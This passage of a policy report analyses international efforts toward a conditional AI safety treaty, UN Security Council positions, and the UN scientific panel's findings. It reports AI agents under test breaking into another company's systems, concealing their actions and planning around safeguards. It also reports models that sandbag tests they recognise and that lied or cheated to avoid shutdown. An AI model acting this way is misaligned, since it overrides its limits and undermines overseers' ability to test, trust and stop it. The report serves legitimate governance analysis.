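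The organisers expect sceptics to call an agreement impossible, so they cite earlier treaties. States negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, despite deep mistrust, and adopted the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty without the largest military powers. The Cold War examples are encouraging, but the mine ban is a poor guide to frontier AI. A state that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer whatever other armies do. An AI treaty without the United States and China would not bind the countries that build nearly all frontier models, and a model that escaped control in one of them would threaten the treaty's members too.

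Governments have listened to the campaign without committing themselves. The organisers report contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in six months, attended by representatives from the EU, the UK, India, Japan and elsewhere. One of these events, in London on 4 December 2025, drew over 140 people from government, industry, civil society and academia, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). The organisers' account of progress includes a workshop during the New Delhi summit but no endorsement of red lines by the states there, and it does not list any government that has endorsed the call or formally replied to it.

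The organisers count Vance, China's premier Li Qiang and Pope Francis among leaders who have "voiced support for binding international guardrails on AI". They do not quote Vance, and the claim about him is very hard to reconcile with his Paris speech or with anything his government told the UN in 2025.

The end-of-2026 deadline will almost certainly pass without the agreement the signatories wanted. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders' call of September 2026, backed by 21 countries and the European Commission, asks for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported an appeal by the UN secretary-general that would give governments until late 2027. The secretary-general would hardly have asked for another year if an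 enforceable agreement had been close.

### The Security Council in September 2025

Two days after the launch, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired a Security Council debate on AI. Yoshua Bengio briefed the members on the red lines campaign and said many researchers were concerned that progress could speed up as companies began to use AI to advance AI research. He also called for technology to verify agreements, since countries may not trust each other. None of the governments that spoke after him that day took up the campaign or automated AI research.

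The table below compares seven positions from the United Nations transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, and several delegates spoke through interpreters, so the exact wording matters less than the substance.

| Speaker | Binding international rules | Wider governance of AI |
|---|---|---|
| António Guterres, UN Secretary-General | A treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control | Coherent global regulation of AI systems "from design to deployment to decommissioning" |
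| United States | None | No centralised control by international bodies |
| China | None specified; AI must stay under human control | A central role for the UN, with norms based on broad consensus |
| Russia | "Universal agreements", with states in the lead | UN coordination, but outside the Security Council |
| United Kingdom | None beyond existing international law | New safeguards for military AI; resilience and research |
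| Pakistan | A ban on applications without meaningful human control | Governance through the UN; no technological monopoly |
| Panama | A regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI | Independent audits and public scrutiny of companies |

None of the seven proposed a trigger. Guterres set a date for only one binding rule, on weapons. In 2023 he had welcomed calls for a new UN entity that might resemble the IAEA. Now he presented the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which can inspect or stop anything, as "practical tools" to make AI safer.

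Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha, asked for the most. He wanted rules for how AI is developed as well as how it is used, and said private development could not continue to escape public scrutiny. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, spoke mainly about war. He said that in that year's conflict with India, one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous loitering munitions against another, and warned that AI shortens the time for diplomacy. A conditional treaty on frontier models would do little about either problem, so Pakistan's support would probably depend more on whether the treaty also gave developing countries access to AI, which Asif listed among his principles.

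Russia's representative warned that the race to outpace rivals could, like the arms race, "pose an existential risk to humanity's future", a stronger warning than most Western governments gave that day. But he also objected to the Council handling the subject, because Western states are overrepresented there, and dismissed the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits as gatherings to which most developing countries were not invited. A treaty based on the Seoul thresholds would therefore initially face Russian opposition, even if Moscow accepted the reason for having thresholds.

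China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, wanted AI to stay controllable but proposed no rule for what should happen if it did not. He also criticized "high fences around a small yard", a phrase that usually refers to American restrictions on technology exports. This objection could become a practical problem for a treaty, because most treaty designs depend on tracking advanced chips, and Chinese officials have grounds to suspect that a tracking system would also be used to deny China access to them.

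Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said that superintelligence was on the horizon and that there was "only one way forward, resilience", by which he meant learning to use AI tools and building them safely into society. He did not promise any limits on their development.

Morocco's suggestion may interest treaty designers more than any of these positions. Its delegate said the Council could consider an approach like Resolution 1540 in case terrorists and other non-state actors obtained AI capabilities. In that 2004 resolution, the Council ordered every UN member to keep weapons of mass destruction away from such groups, without waiting for a treaty. The Council has rarely made general law for all states in this way. Morocco's version would deal with theft and misuse and would not restrain the companies that build the models, but like a conditional treaty, it would have governments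 prepare for a defined danger before it arrived. Any permanent member could veto it, and Russia had just argued that the Council should leave AI to other bodies.

### What British ministers told Parliament

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked in the British Parliament what plans the government had to propose "an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the parliamentary record. He thanked ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, for its support.

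The minister agreed that international collaboration was essential, because many nations are developing AI. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) shows that the minister cited the deputy prime minister's speech to the Security Council as evidence of Britain's commitment, though the speech had not proposed a moratorium. According to Hersey's *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (2026), the main argument was that Britain could best protect itself from future harms by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI. A country with strong AI companies and a good testing institute has more influence over how others behave. But every country that wants to lead can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they end up in the race that a moratorium is supposed to prevent.

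Other answers from the same winter are more cautious and commit the government to less:

- **17 December 2025.** Asked about the risks of superintelligent AI, Baroness Lloyd of Effra wrote that there was considerable uncertainty but that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- **3 February 2026.** Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive and what it would do to the country. Lord Leong replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. In the same exchange, which Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) reproduces, he said the government would "legislate where necessary" without stifling innovation.
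- **5 March 2026.** A written question asked how departments coordinated their preparations for loss of control. The junior minister Kanishka Narayan answered that many experts took the possibility seriously and pointed to the AI Security Institute's research, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

Some members of Parliament want much more. In a debate on 8 January, according to Westminster Brief, a peer urged ministers to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. ControlAI drafted a bill with similar aims, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced. The bill has very little chance of becoming law because it is a private member's bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

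Ministers neither accepted nor refused a conditional agreement, because none of these questions concerned one. They dismissed a moratorium, but that is a different proposal, since a moratorium would not wait for a trigger. "Ignored" is therefore the right grade for these answers. A government that is unsure whether superintelligence is possible, or whether it will arrive by 2030, is close to the government Barten had in mind. His supporters in Parliament might get a more revealing answer if they asked ministers what finding by the AI Security Institute would persuade them to support a pause.

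These exchanges are all British, and they are a poor guide to how ministers in Ottawa, Brussels or Washington would reply.

### The American case against global governance

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which supports cooperation among like-minded countries on developing AI "in line with our shared values". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) quotes the plan's objection that too many such efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. At this stage the administration objected to what international bodies had produced, and a better agreement among friendly countries remained conceivable.

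Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, went further at the Security Council debate in September. He said the United States "totally" rejected any attempt by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endangered progress. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that the United States had struck a different tone less than a year earlier, when it hosted the Council's previous debate on AI.

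In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios shortened his September sentence to "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The new wording is broader. In September he had also praised "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", and a lawyer could have argued that a treaty between governments, with each country's own institute testing its own models, involved no centralised control. The February sentence leaves little room for that argument. Kratsios did not mention a conditional treaty in either speech, but he rejected the wider category to which it belongs, so this report grades the American response as "rejected".

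Kratsios thinks AI can bring enormous gains in prosperity and that slow adoption is now the bottleneck. In his view, rules aimed at speculative dangers delay fairly certain gains, protect established companies from competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he believes the world abandoned for decades out of fear when it could have been the basis for abundance. He also argued that centralised control introduced in the name of safety makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for tyranny. He accepts that the public needs some regulation before it will trust AI, but wants each nation to write its own, sector by sector.

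A supporter of his position could add further objections to a conditional treaty. Whoever decides whether the trigger has been met could stop the most valuable industry in the leading country. Kratsios told the Delhi summit that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Countries that are behind would gain from any pause that held the leader back, so they would have a motive to press for a low threshold and a strict reading of the evidence. If another party cheated, the leading country could lose its lead permanently by complying. Verification might also mean letting foreign inspectors into American data centres. These objections are serious, and a treaty would need to answer each of them.

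The argument about cost is much weaker against a conditional treaty than against an immediate ban. If the dangers are as speculative as Kratsios believes, the trigger will not be met, and the United States will have taken on only some testing and reporting. His preference for local rules is reasonable for deciding how a country's schools and hospitals use AI, but a country cannot decide by itself whether a model that a foreign company has lost control of will attack its networks.

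Domestic politics may explain some of the hostility. Kraus describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy, because the term has covered misinformation, diversity and climate change as well as dangerous capabilities. A treaty limited to loss of control would leave out the first three subjects, which might help with some opponents. But Kratsios listed existential risk alongside social equity and "climate catastrophism", so a narrower text would not have satisfied him in 2025.

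### How other states replied

Nobody at the Security Council answered Kratsios directly, but several speeches amount to replies. Guterres and the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, drew the opposite lesson from nuclear history, that states built institutions to control a dangerous technology and should do so again. Both lessons can be true, since the rules that made reactors expensive and the treaties that limited weapons are largely separate. A conditional treaty would borrow from both. Its verification would resemble arms control, while Barten took his ceiling on risk from the nuclear industry, and Kratsios's warning about excessive caution applies to that ceiling.

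Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, reversed the argument about tyranny, saying that a few countries and private companies already hold immense power over everyone else through AI and that limiting it would take a global framework. Without global governance, countries like Sierra Leone have to live with decisions made in California. Asif added that attempts to monopolise strategic advantage would fail. The French representative warned that separate national rules would produce rival models of governance and deepen the divide between countries, which no state should want.

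Lee, who was chairing, accepted part of the American view. He said that reversing technological progress "like the Luddites" was neither possible nor realistic, and that countries should compete for their national interest while cooperating for the benefit of humankind. A conditional treaty is meant to do roughly that, with the trigger marking the point at which competition has to stop.

These replies make a good case for some kind of global governance, but they do not explain why the leading country should accept a halt that other countries could trigger. Bengio came closest when he asked for better verification, since a leading country that can confirm its rivals have stopped has less to lose by stopping. The most promising response may be Ó hÉigeartaigh's. After Paris, he argued that any cooperation realistically needs American support, which would be easier to get for a narrow agreement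 on the security of the most advanced models than for one that also covered inclusion and social harms. He also thought that a major incident might change minds in the leading countries.

By June 2026 the US administration had shown a small sign of openness to international coordination. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told an event at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the White House was still "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and on identifying "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination". Nextgov reports that he said the administration was still discussing this and had not yet decided.

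Helberg did not mention loss of control or automated AI research, but his phrase suggests which kind of trigger an American government might find easiest to accept. A finding that a model could do damage is a forecast, and the administration had spent a year dismissing forecasts as speculation. A hacked power grid is a real-world harm, and so is an incident like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A treaty triggered by a serious incident would fit his remark better than one triggered by a test result, but it would mean waiting until somebody had been hurt.

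In the same week, Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to voluntarily let the government examine their models for cybersecurity and national security threats before release. Nextgov's account of the order mentions no power to require a pause. These reviews would still give American officials practice in judging unreleased models, which they would need if they ever had to decide whether a trigger had been met.

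## The UN scientific panel on AI: evidence without recommendations

While the Trump administration was rejecting global governance of AI, UN member states set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to study the technology. The Panel's 40 members come from every region, including two from the United States and two from China, and none represents a government. A conditional treaty needs somebody to judge whether its trigger has occurred. The text that created the Panel gives it a much smaller job than that, although it can look like the obvious choice for the role.

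### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, calls for one summary report a year from the Panel, plus thematic briefs whenever the members see a need. These must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The members may explain how a danger arises and how other industries handle similar dangers, but they may not tell governments which policy to choose. They are to synthesise and analyse existing research, and the resolution gives them no right to test a model or demand documents from a company.

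The rule against prescribing resembles the one the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under. It probably helped the resolution pass, because a panel that cannot make recommendations is far from centralised control of AI. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Any government could have requested one, including the United States, whose representative told the Security Council four weeks later that it "totally" rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

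During the negotiations, governments also barred the Panel from taking up military AI, even on its own initiative. The second revised draft of the UN General Assembly resolution, from June 2025, noted only that the Global Digital Compact dealt with the non-military domain. The third revision, later that month, applied this limit to the resolution itself. The fourth, of 17 July, extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final text kept those words. The Panel's members interpret the limit strictly, and their first report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would ideally cover military models too, so the Panel could assess only part of what such a treaty would regulate.

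The Secretary-General recommends 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. Governments can nominate candidates, but no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so once appointed. The resolution does not exclude people who work for AI companies.

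The Assembly appointed all 40 panel members in February 2026. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* described this as the launch of the first global scientific body dedicated to assessing AI. Euronews (2026) reported that the decision went to a vote. The Assembly normally votes only when a member state asks it to, so at least one government was unwilling to approve the list by consensus. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

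The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments and other interested parties, at which the Panel presents its report. The seven listed subjects include safe and trustworthy systems, human oversight, open-source software and help for developing countries. Thresholds, incidents and loss of control are not on the list, though a willing chair could include them under safety. Two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary of each meeting, and governments do not have to approve the summary. Governments are due to negotiate only a set of "common understandings on priority areas". The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, will lead those consultations, and the result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

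Resolution 79/325 contains none of the four parts of a conditional treaty and does not mention automated AI research. It creates a body that might one day judge whether a trigger has been met, but it defines no trigger. Its grade is therefore "ignored".

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, about three months after its first meeting and a few days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They describe the report as a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. The first full report is due in 2027.

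The UN's climate reports attach graded labels such as "high confidence" to their main findings. The AI Panel has no such scale, so readers have to judge how sure its members are from their wording and the evidence they cite.

| Finding | How firmly the Panel puts it | Evidence it offers |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of losing control of AI agents grows as they gain autonomy | As a fact; the risk grows "significantly" | No study in that passage; elsewhere, research on models that lied and cheated to avoid being shut down |
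| Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking | As a fact | A 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Development is outpacing safeguards and governance | As a fact that already holds | Six problems with testing, such as models that recognise when someone is testing them |
| AI systems increasingly contribute to AI research | As a fact | Two benchmarks of research and engineering tasks |
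| This will speed up AI progress | As something "some forecasters expect" | A report that AI writes 75% of developers' new code |
| The gap between capabilities and safeguards could end in catastrophe | As something that "may" happen | No probability and no date |

The Panel is most confident that current safeguards are weak and least confident about what will result. This is sensible, because researchers can observe that a safeguard is missing but can only forecast a catastrophe. The claim that the risk of losing control grows significantly as AI systems become more autonomous matters most to a treaty, but it has the weakest support. It is plausible, but the members give no measure of the risk, so nobody can say when it has grown too large.

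According to the panel's members, developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. A model that recognises a test and can deceive may deliberately do badly on it to appear less dangerous than it is. The members conclude that, without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on the goodwill of companies. This is a serious problem for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, whose trigger depends on test results. If a model can hide an ability, an institute could test it honestly and still let the training run continue.

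The 2024 advisory body had left automated AI research off its list of possible thresholds, but the Panel treats it as a cause of the danger. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, though their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The members call these scores a lower bound because models have improved since then. They describe a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development, and say this makes loss of control more likely because people find it harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart them.

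The 75% figure for new code is poor evidence of such a loop, because people may still decide which experiments to run and how to interpret the results. Anthropic's estimate of the share of research and development that AI did on its own comes closer to what a trigger would need to measure. The Panel's report describes automated AI research as a risk but names no level of automation at which anyone should act.

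The panel's members say very little about thresholds in general. They note that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds, and that these thresholds lack standard tests and outside verification. They do not propose a threshold, return to the three that the advisory body suggested in 2024, or ask whether governments should agree on any.

The members sometimes come close to breaking the rule against prescribing policy. They write that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and they call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. But they do not propose a treaty or a pause. The plainest appeals came from individuals in the Panel's press release, where Ressa called the risks "to our species" too high and Guterres urged leaders to act together without delay.

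The report's main contribution to the debate about treaties may be what the Panel's members call the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they make large decisions about AI, but the evidence may come too late for those decisions to help. A conditional treaty would partly solve this problem, because states would agree on their response before the evidence arrived. But triggering that response would still require evidence, and a strict standard of proof would bring back the delay the treaty was meant to remove. MIRI uses much the same reasoning to argue for immediately banning the most advanced AI training. The Panel's finding supports both proposals over waiting, but it does not show which is better.

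### What the Panel concluded from the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Panel's first thematic brief, released on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York, was about this incident.

In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system. The Panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

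The Panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. Its members are more worried about how companies train AI agents. Current methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Better security would help with the cybersecurity failures but might not be enough to control such agents, because agents that understand a safeguard may be able to plan around it. The Panel concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is stronger language than anything in its July report.

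According to its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also cautions that although people eventually stopped these agents, this does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

The members also do not say clearly whether OpenAI lost control. They describe the incident as a warning of one possible route to loss of control. By their own definition, it could count as an actual case, because for some time nobody reliably constrained the agents, or it could fall short, because people did stop them. A scientific brief can leave this question open, but a body deciding whether a treaty's trigger had been met would have to answer it, because the duty to pause would depend on the answer.

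AI failures can cross national borders, and the Panel finds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a good argument for sharing incident reports across borders. Sharing them would also make a conditional treaty easier to run, because a treaty triggered by a serious incident would need a common way to report incidents and compare their severity. The Panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, the UN's term for states acting together against a common threat. Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the brief came out.

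The Panel reviews existing practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity rather than making recommendations. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who works on AI engineering and safety, pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, but warned that these may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor. Governments can treat the review as a list of options, though the summary does not include an agreement to stop development among them or mention automated AI research.

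### Misalignment or negligence?

Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) published the most detailed criticism of the brief, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the Panel mistook an ordinary corporate failure for a new kind of danger. In their view, the system did what its makers built it to do, and harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces the rules weakly. They think talk of misaligned agents shifts the blame from the company to its software and helps AI companies advertise how powerful their models are.

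Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's language. The Panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. But it then compares the agents' reasoning to "motivated reasoning" in people and writes that some agents "willingly" risked getting no reward to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues consider the agents' written reasoning to be only text that is plausible given the training data and context, and therefore poor evidence of intentions.

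The Panel had already addressed some of this criticism. It said that people had overlooked basic security, and it attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". It also discussed liability, the remedy the critics prefer, and noted the difficulty of proving what caused a harm, defining reasonable care, and paying for losses too large for one firm. The charge that the Panel excused OpenAI is therefore overstated. The objection to its language is stronger, because readers who are told that agents willingly take risks for their group will easily forget a disclaimer.

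The two explanations are compatible. A company can test a model negligently, and the model can also have learned to pursue goals its makers did not want. Liability is a good way to make companies more careful, but it works mainly after someone has suffered a loss, and it cannot compensate people if a catastrophe destroys the courts. The critics reply that liability is reason enough to act and does not depend on contested predictions of disaster. They are probably right about incidents of the size seen so far.

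The Panel and its critics had much the same public record of a single incident, but they disagreed about what kind of event it was. If a conditional treaty's trigger were "evidence that developers are losing control", one side could say that the summer of 2026 had met it, and the other that the incident showed only a company's lax security. A better trigger would name something both sides could observe, such as agents under test gaining access to an outside company's systems, whatever the cause.

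### How independent the Panel is

Tucker and colleagues also complain of the Panel's "structural opacity". The complaint has some basis in the Panel's founding text, Resolution 79/325, which requires members to disclose their conflicts of interest but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It does require donations to be public. The preliminary report lists members by country but not by employer, so readers cannot tell from it whether a member works for an AI company.

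The Panel depends on the UN for its staff. The UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates its secretariat, and nine officials from UN bodies served as rapporteurs for the first report. Governments told the secretariat to manage within existing resources, so the Panel also draws on donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund. None of these donors builds leading AI models, but a sceptic in Washington could point out that a panel with UN staff called a UN platform a promising option.

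Each member of the Panel has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the Panel's preliminary report. The members had full discretion over what to include in the report. The three people who helped to draft and edit it answered to the Panel on its content and to the United Nations University only on administrative matters. The Panel's press release overstates the members' independence when it says they serve "independent of any government, company or institution", since members can have jobs and the resolution allows two of them to share an employer.

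This arrangement gives the scientists more freedom than those on the climate panel, whose report summaries governments approve line by line. The drawback is that governments can disown the AI Panel's findings more easily, because they haven't approved any of them. The United States, for example, can accept the Panel's existence and ignore everything it writes.

Bengio has recommended if-then commitments, the company equivalent of a conditional treaty, and he briefed the Security Council on the red lines campaign in 2025. He also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the Panel cites for its evidence dilemma and several other findings, so some of the Panel's central points rest on earlier work by its own co-chair. That does not make the findings wrong, and the 39 other members had the chance to object. But an opponent of a treaty would certainly raise Bengio's involvement if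 the Panel ever declared that a trigger had occurred.

### Could the Panel judge a trigger?

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty needs judges who can test a model during training and examine its inner workings. The Panel has no such access. Its brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. The Panel could use this evidence only because the companies had made the incident public. It would have no evidence to synthesise if a laboratory found something alarming in an unreleased model and didn't disclose it.

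The panel is quick for a UN body, and the resolution lets members issue briefs whenever they like. But the brief came out at least seven weeks after the incident ended, which is much too slow to interrupt a training run, and an annual report is slower. The preliminary report gives 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions. In November, Anthropic (2026) reported a score of 74.2% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, but that was with tools, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

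William MacAskill proposes that a panel of experts use benchmarks to decide when automated research has crossed a threshold. This plan would suit the UN's experts better, because they already follow the relevant benchmarks and could assess an industry-wide trend without having to reach a verdict in the middle of a single training run. But the most useful numbers, such as the share of research that AI does without people, come from inside the companies, so the treaty would have to require companies to report them.

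The Panel is more independent than national institutes that judge only their own country's models. If China announced that one of its models had met the trigger and that American companies must now stop too, the US government would suspect a trick. Confirmation from a body with members from both countries would be more convincing than a statement from the Chinese institute, provided the body could see the test results.

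The Panel may not prescribe policy, but it could still support a treaty that named a factual trigger, such as a model's ability to disable its own monitoring. The Panel could report whether the evidence showed that ability, and the treaty would set the consequence. Scholefield and colleagues instead ask whether a risk is "unacceptable". That depends on how much danger people are willing to live with, which is a political question the Panel could not answer without breaking its mandate. Governments would need to agree on the acceptable level of risk before a treaty could use the Panel.

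The Panel would also need a rule for settling disagreements. Its members describe their job as documenting both scientific consensus and dispute, and the resolution does not say how they should decide a contested finding. If 22 members thought a model had met the trigger and 18 did not, the Panel could fairly report both views, but governments would still not know whether to stop.

The most realistic role for the Panel is therefore as a reviewer. National institutes would run the tests, and the Panel would check their methods and compare their results, with confidential access guaranteed by the treaty. The Panel's members say they are ready to take on new tasks from member states. The General Assembly could assign these when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, though the resolution also allows it to reconsider then whether the Panel should continue.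 No state has a veto in the Assembly, so the United States could not block a wider mandate alone. However, American and Chinese companies develop almost all of the leading models, and the United States could still deny the Panel access to the American ones.

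## The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 the Panel presented its preliminary report to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Over two days in Geneva, governments discussed AI with companies, researchers and campaigners. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the meeting. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Tammsaar gave larger figures of 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, but he was counting people who had registered.

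The United Nations (2026) announced four themes in June: the opportunities and implications of AI, AI divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. One of the four discussion groups therefore covered safety, along with how different countries' rules could work together.

The meeting could not have produced a treaty, because its only official outcome was a summary by the co-chairs, ambassadors López and Tammsaar. A negotiated text shows what all the governments involved could accept, whereas this summary is the two ambassadors' account of what they heard. No government has agreed to it, so any government can disown it. Because governments could not veto its wording, López and Tammsaar were free to report a proposal that had only one supporter. If they left an idea out, it was more likely because few speakers raised it or because they thought it unimportant than because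 a government objected.

### What Guterres asked for

According to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' machine-generated transcript of the first morning, António Guterres opened the Dialogue by warning that AI was spreading faster than institutions could respond, that a handful of companies and countries controlled it, and that machine-made lies could now persuade as well as the truth. He said AI systems were writing code and making choices with less and less human oversight, and that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed", but did not say which lines he meant.

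He then named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. On safety, he wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". A conditional treaty would need both, but Guterres proposed no consequence for a bad result. He was also talking about checking models, not whether states keep their promises. He did not repeat his 2023 support for an agency like the IAEA.

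Guterres was far more specific about children. Under the pledge he proposed, a company would have to prove that a system is safe before children can use it, stop it from generating sexual images of children, and make sure it connects a child in distress to a human being. The first rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, as medicines regulation does. He did not ask for the same proof from companies training frontier models, though a failure there could hurt many more people. One reason may be that a company can test how a chatbot answers a distressed teenager, while nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. It is also much easier to get governments to agree on protecting children.

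His red lines concerned decisions that people must not hand over to machines in courts, hospitals and policing. He also repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, while acknowledging that the Dialogue covers only civilian AI. His other two priorities were money and skills for developing countries, including a Global Fund for AI, and public reporting by AI companies of their systems' carbon, water and land footprints.

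### The United States, China and the European Union

The American representative, Strickland, spoke on the second afternoon. She said that industry knows the state and direction of AI development and government does not, so voluntary cooperation between them is "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet new challenges without stifling innovation. In the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, her tone was milder than Michael Kratsios's in New Delhi in February, and she did not repeat his rejection of global governance. But her claim that only voluntary cooperation can work rules out a treaty with a duty to stop, so the American position is still graded "rejected".

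Her point about knowledge is a difficulty for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would have government institutes judge models that companies understand better. But it can also support the opposite conclusion, because officials who know too little can require companies to tell them more. Jaan Tallinn, a member of the UN's 2024 advisory body, spoke later that day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. He listed the companies' greater knowledge among the problems governments have to solve.

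China's industry minister said that all countries have an equal right to develop and benefit from AI. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governance, with rules based on broad consensus, and he praised Chinese open models such as DeepSeek for making AI cheaper to adopt. He mentioned "unforeseen" risks but said nothing like China's 2023 remark about a pause button. He also invited the delegates to Shanghai, where China founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization later that month. Open models complicate a conditional treaty because a pause cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so testers would have to find the danger before release.

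Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, spoke for the European Union. He said frontier AI had reached abilities that nobody could have imagined even a few weeks earlier, and that EU law intervenes only when a risk is too high or unacceptable. He offered to share the EU's experience but did not propose a global version of its binding rules, which include a compute threshold. Germany announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, adding another body that could test models if a treaty required it. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, talked mostly about its development projects, including AI tools in more than 40 African languages.

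### The governments that raised binding rules

A few smaller states wanted more than voluntary cooperation. The table shows the main proposals from the two plenary sessions for governments.

| Country | What its speaker proposed | What the rules would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | A binding global framework, because voluntary guidelines do not stop harm | The use of AI, with human rights applying at every stage |
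| Luxembourg | Binding international rules wherever voluntary principles fall short | Military AI was the example |
| Eswatini | Rules that authorities can audit and enforce, within and across borders | Safety, privacy, children, human control of AI |
| Georgia | A "robust international legal architecture" | Concentrated power and threats to stability |
| Bahrain | Exploratory work towards a study of a global AI treaty | AI-related risks, with respect for national priorities |

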